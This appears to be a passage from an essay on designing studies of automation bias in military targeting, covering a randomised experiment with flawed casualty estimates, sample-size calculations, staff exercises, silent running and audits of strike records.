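- **Flawed advice:** the program estimates 8 deaths and cites the population table.

All participants have the same evidence, so everyone can find the right number. The group without advice is essential because people also overlook things unaided. If 40 per cent of that group miss the note, compared with 70 per cent of the group given flawed advice, the program has made the error more common. If both figures are 40 per cent, the program has not made the error more common, even though many people accepted its wrong estimate.

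Before this case, all participants would work through five easier ones, in which those who have the program would get correct estimates from it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If every second estimate in the experiment were wrong, participants would soon become suspicious, and the study would underestimate how often they would follow a usually reliable program at work.

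Participants would write down the expected deaths, approve or refuse that evening's strike, and explain their decision. To count errors fairly, researchers would record both the flawed advice that participants follow and the sound advice they reject, since rejecting sound advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the airliner as civilian.

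Two lawyers who don't know which group each participant was in would read the participants' reasons. They would note whether each answer mentions the number of residents, the purpose of the strike, the uncertainty and the option of waiting, regardless of whether they agree with the verdict. Comparing officers only with officers and lawyers only with lawyers would keep differences in professional training from affecting this measure.

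The computer would log how long participants spend on each page, since total time alone can't show whether someone finished early because the program did the arithmetic or because they never opened the surveillance note.

Agreement between assessors also needs careful interpretation, because a shared mistake can raise it. If a share *p* of a group approves the strike, two randomly chosen members give the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 0.50 at 50 per cent approval, but rises to 0.545 if flawed advice raises approval to 65 per cent. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for assessors who caught the error and those who didn't.

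Afterwards, the researchers would have to show participants the error and explain it, because people can keep repeating a program's mistakes after they stop using it.

### How many people it would take

The sample size depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose that half of the participants would approve the strike without advice, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 65 per cent with flawed advice. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the advice has no effect, and want an 80 per cent chance (the "power" of the study) of detecting the rise if it is real. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

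n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.65, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 166.4

or 167 people per group and 501 in all. A slightly different version of the formula gives about 170 per group.

The required sample size depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise from 50 to 75 per cent would take 55 people per group, but detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,560. A small experiment that found no significant effect would therefore not show that advice is harmless. The figure of 167 also assumes one main comparison, chosen in advance, between flawed advice and none. If researchers gave all three comparisons between groups equal status and tightened the significance level to account for this,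 they would need about 223 people per group.

Recruiting 501 professionals would be hard but not unrealistic. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets and got 236 responses, a rate of about 45 per cent, at which researchers would have to invite about 1,120 people. But the cadets were taking a compulsory course, received a little course credit and typically needed 12 minutes, whereas reviewing six target files might take two hours. Armed forces also have far fewer legal advisers than cadets. The study would probably need several countries, with random assignment within each, because American and Israeli officers gave different answers in the earlier experiment on casualty limits.

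An extra answer from the same person would add less information than an answer from a new person, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If each participant judged six test cases and the correlation between a person's answers were 0.3, the six answers would carry as much information as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 independent ones, so about 70 people per group would be enough. But participants in the flawed-advice group would see six wrong estimates instead of one, and would probably stop trusting the program halfway through.

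### Exercises, silent running and audits

The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a headquarters. Its participants work alone, have no subordinates and have no other targets waiting. A staff exercise could include colleagues, differences in rank and a queue of targets. Researchers could plant the outdated population table in the intelligence database and follow it from desk to desk, noting who might have caught the error and why they didn't. An exercise might well have revealed that nobody was responsible for checking the age of the intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.

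However, exercises involve few teams. Suppose five staffs work with the program and five without it, and all five with the program catch the planted error but only two of the others do. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Exercises are therefore better for finding out how errors get through than for measuring how often they do.

Armed forces already measure some aspects of human-autonomy teams. Kahn and colleagues relay a report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System and about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. That comparison doesn't show whether the 20 people noticed as many mistakes. Planting a few errors in the next exercise would help measure this and add little to the exercise's cost.

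In silent running, the program produces estimates alongside a real staff, who don't see them. Researchers can then compare its estimates with the staff's for every proposed strike, including those the commander refuses, and later check both against what happened. This would test the program on real data, which has gaps and delays that an invented file lacks. Researchers couldn't use it to study automation bias, because the staff can't defer to estimates they haven't seen.

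Silent running also shares a problem with live trials, since the force may have a warning that its commander can't see. An independent officer could compare the two sets of estimates and alert the commander whenever the program predicts substantially more deaths than the staff. Researchers would lose the staff's unaided decision in those cases, but they would keep both estimates, recorded before the alert. They could avoid the problem altogether by running the program later on files from closed cases, provided nobody had added information to them after the decision.

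An audit of strike records can cover far more cases and is the only one of these methods that includes both real decisions made with the program's help and their consequences. But nobody assigned the program at random. Suppose that harm estimates are off by an average of 6 deaths in cities and 2 in villages, with or without the program. If 80 per cent of the strikes with the program are in cities, their average error is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. If only 20 per cent of the other strikes are in cities, their average error is 2.8. The program would seem to make estimates much worse even though it had no effect.

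Auditors can compare similar strikes, such as those in cities, only on characteristics that somebody recorded. A useful record would therefore include the type of area, the time available, the staff's estimate before they saw the program's, the program's estimate and version number, the final figure, and a sentence explaining any change. It would also let staff enter "unknown" without having to justify it.
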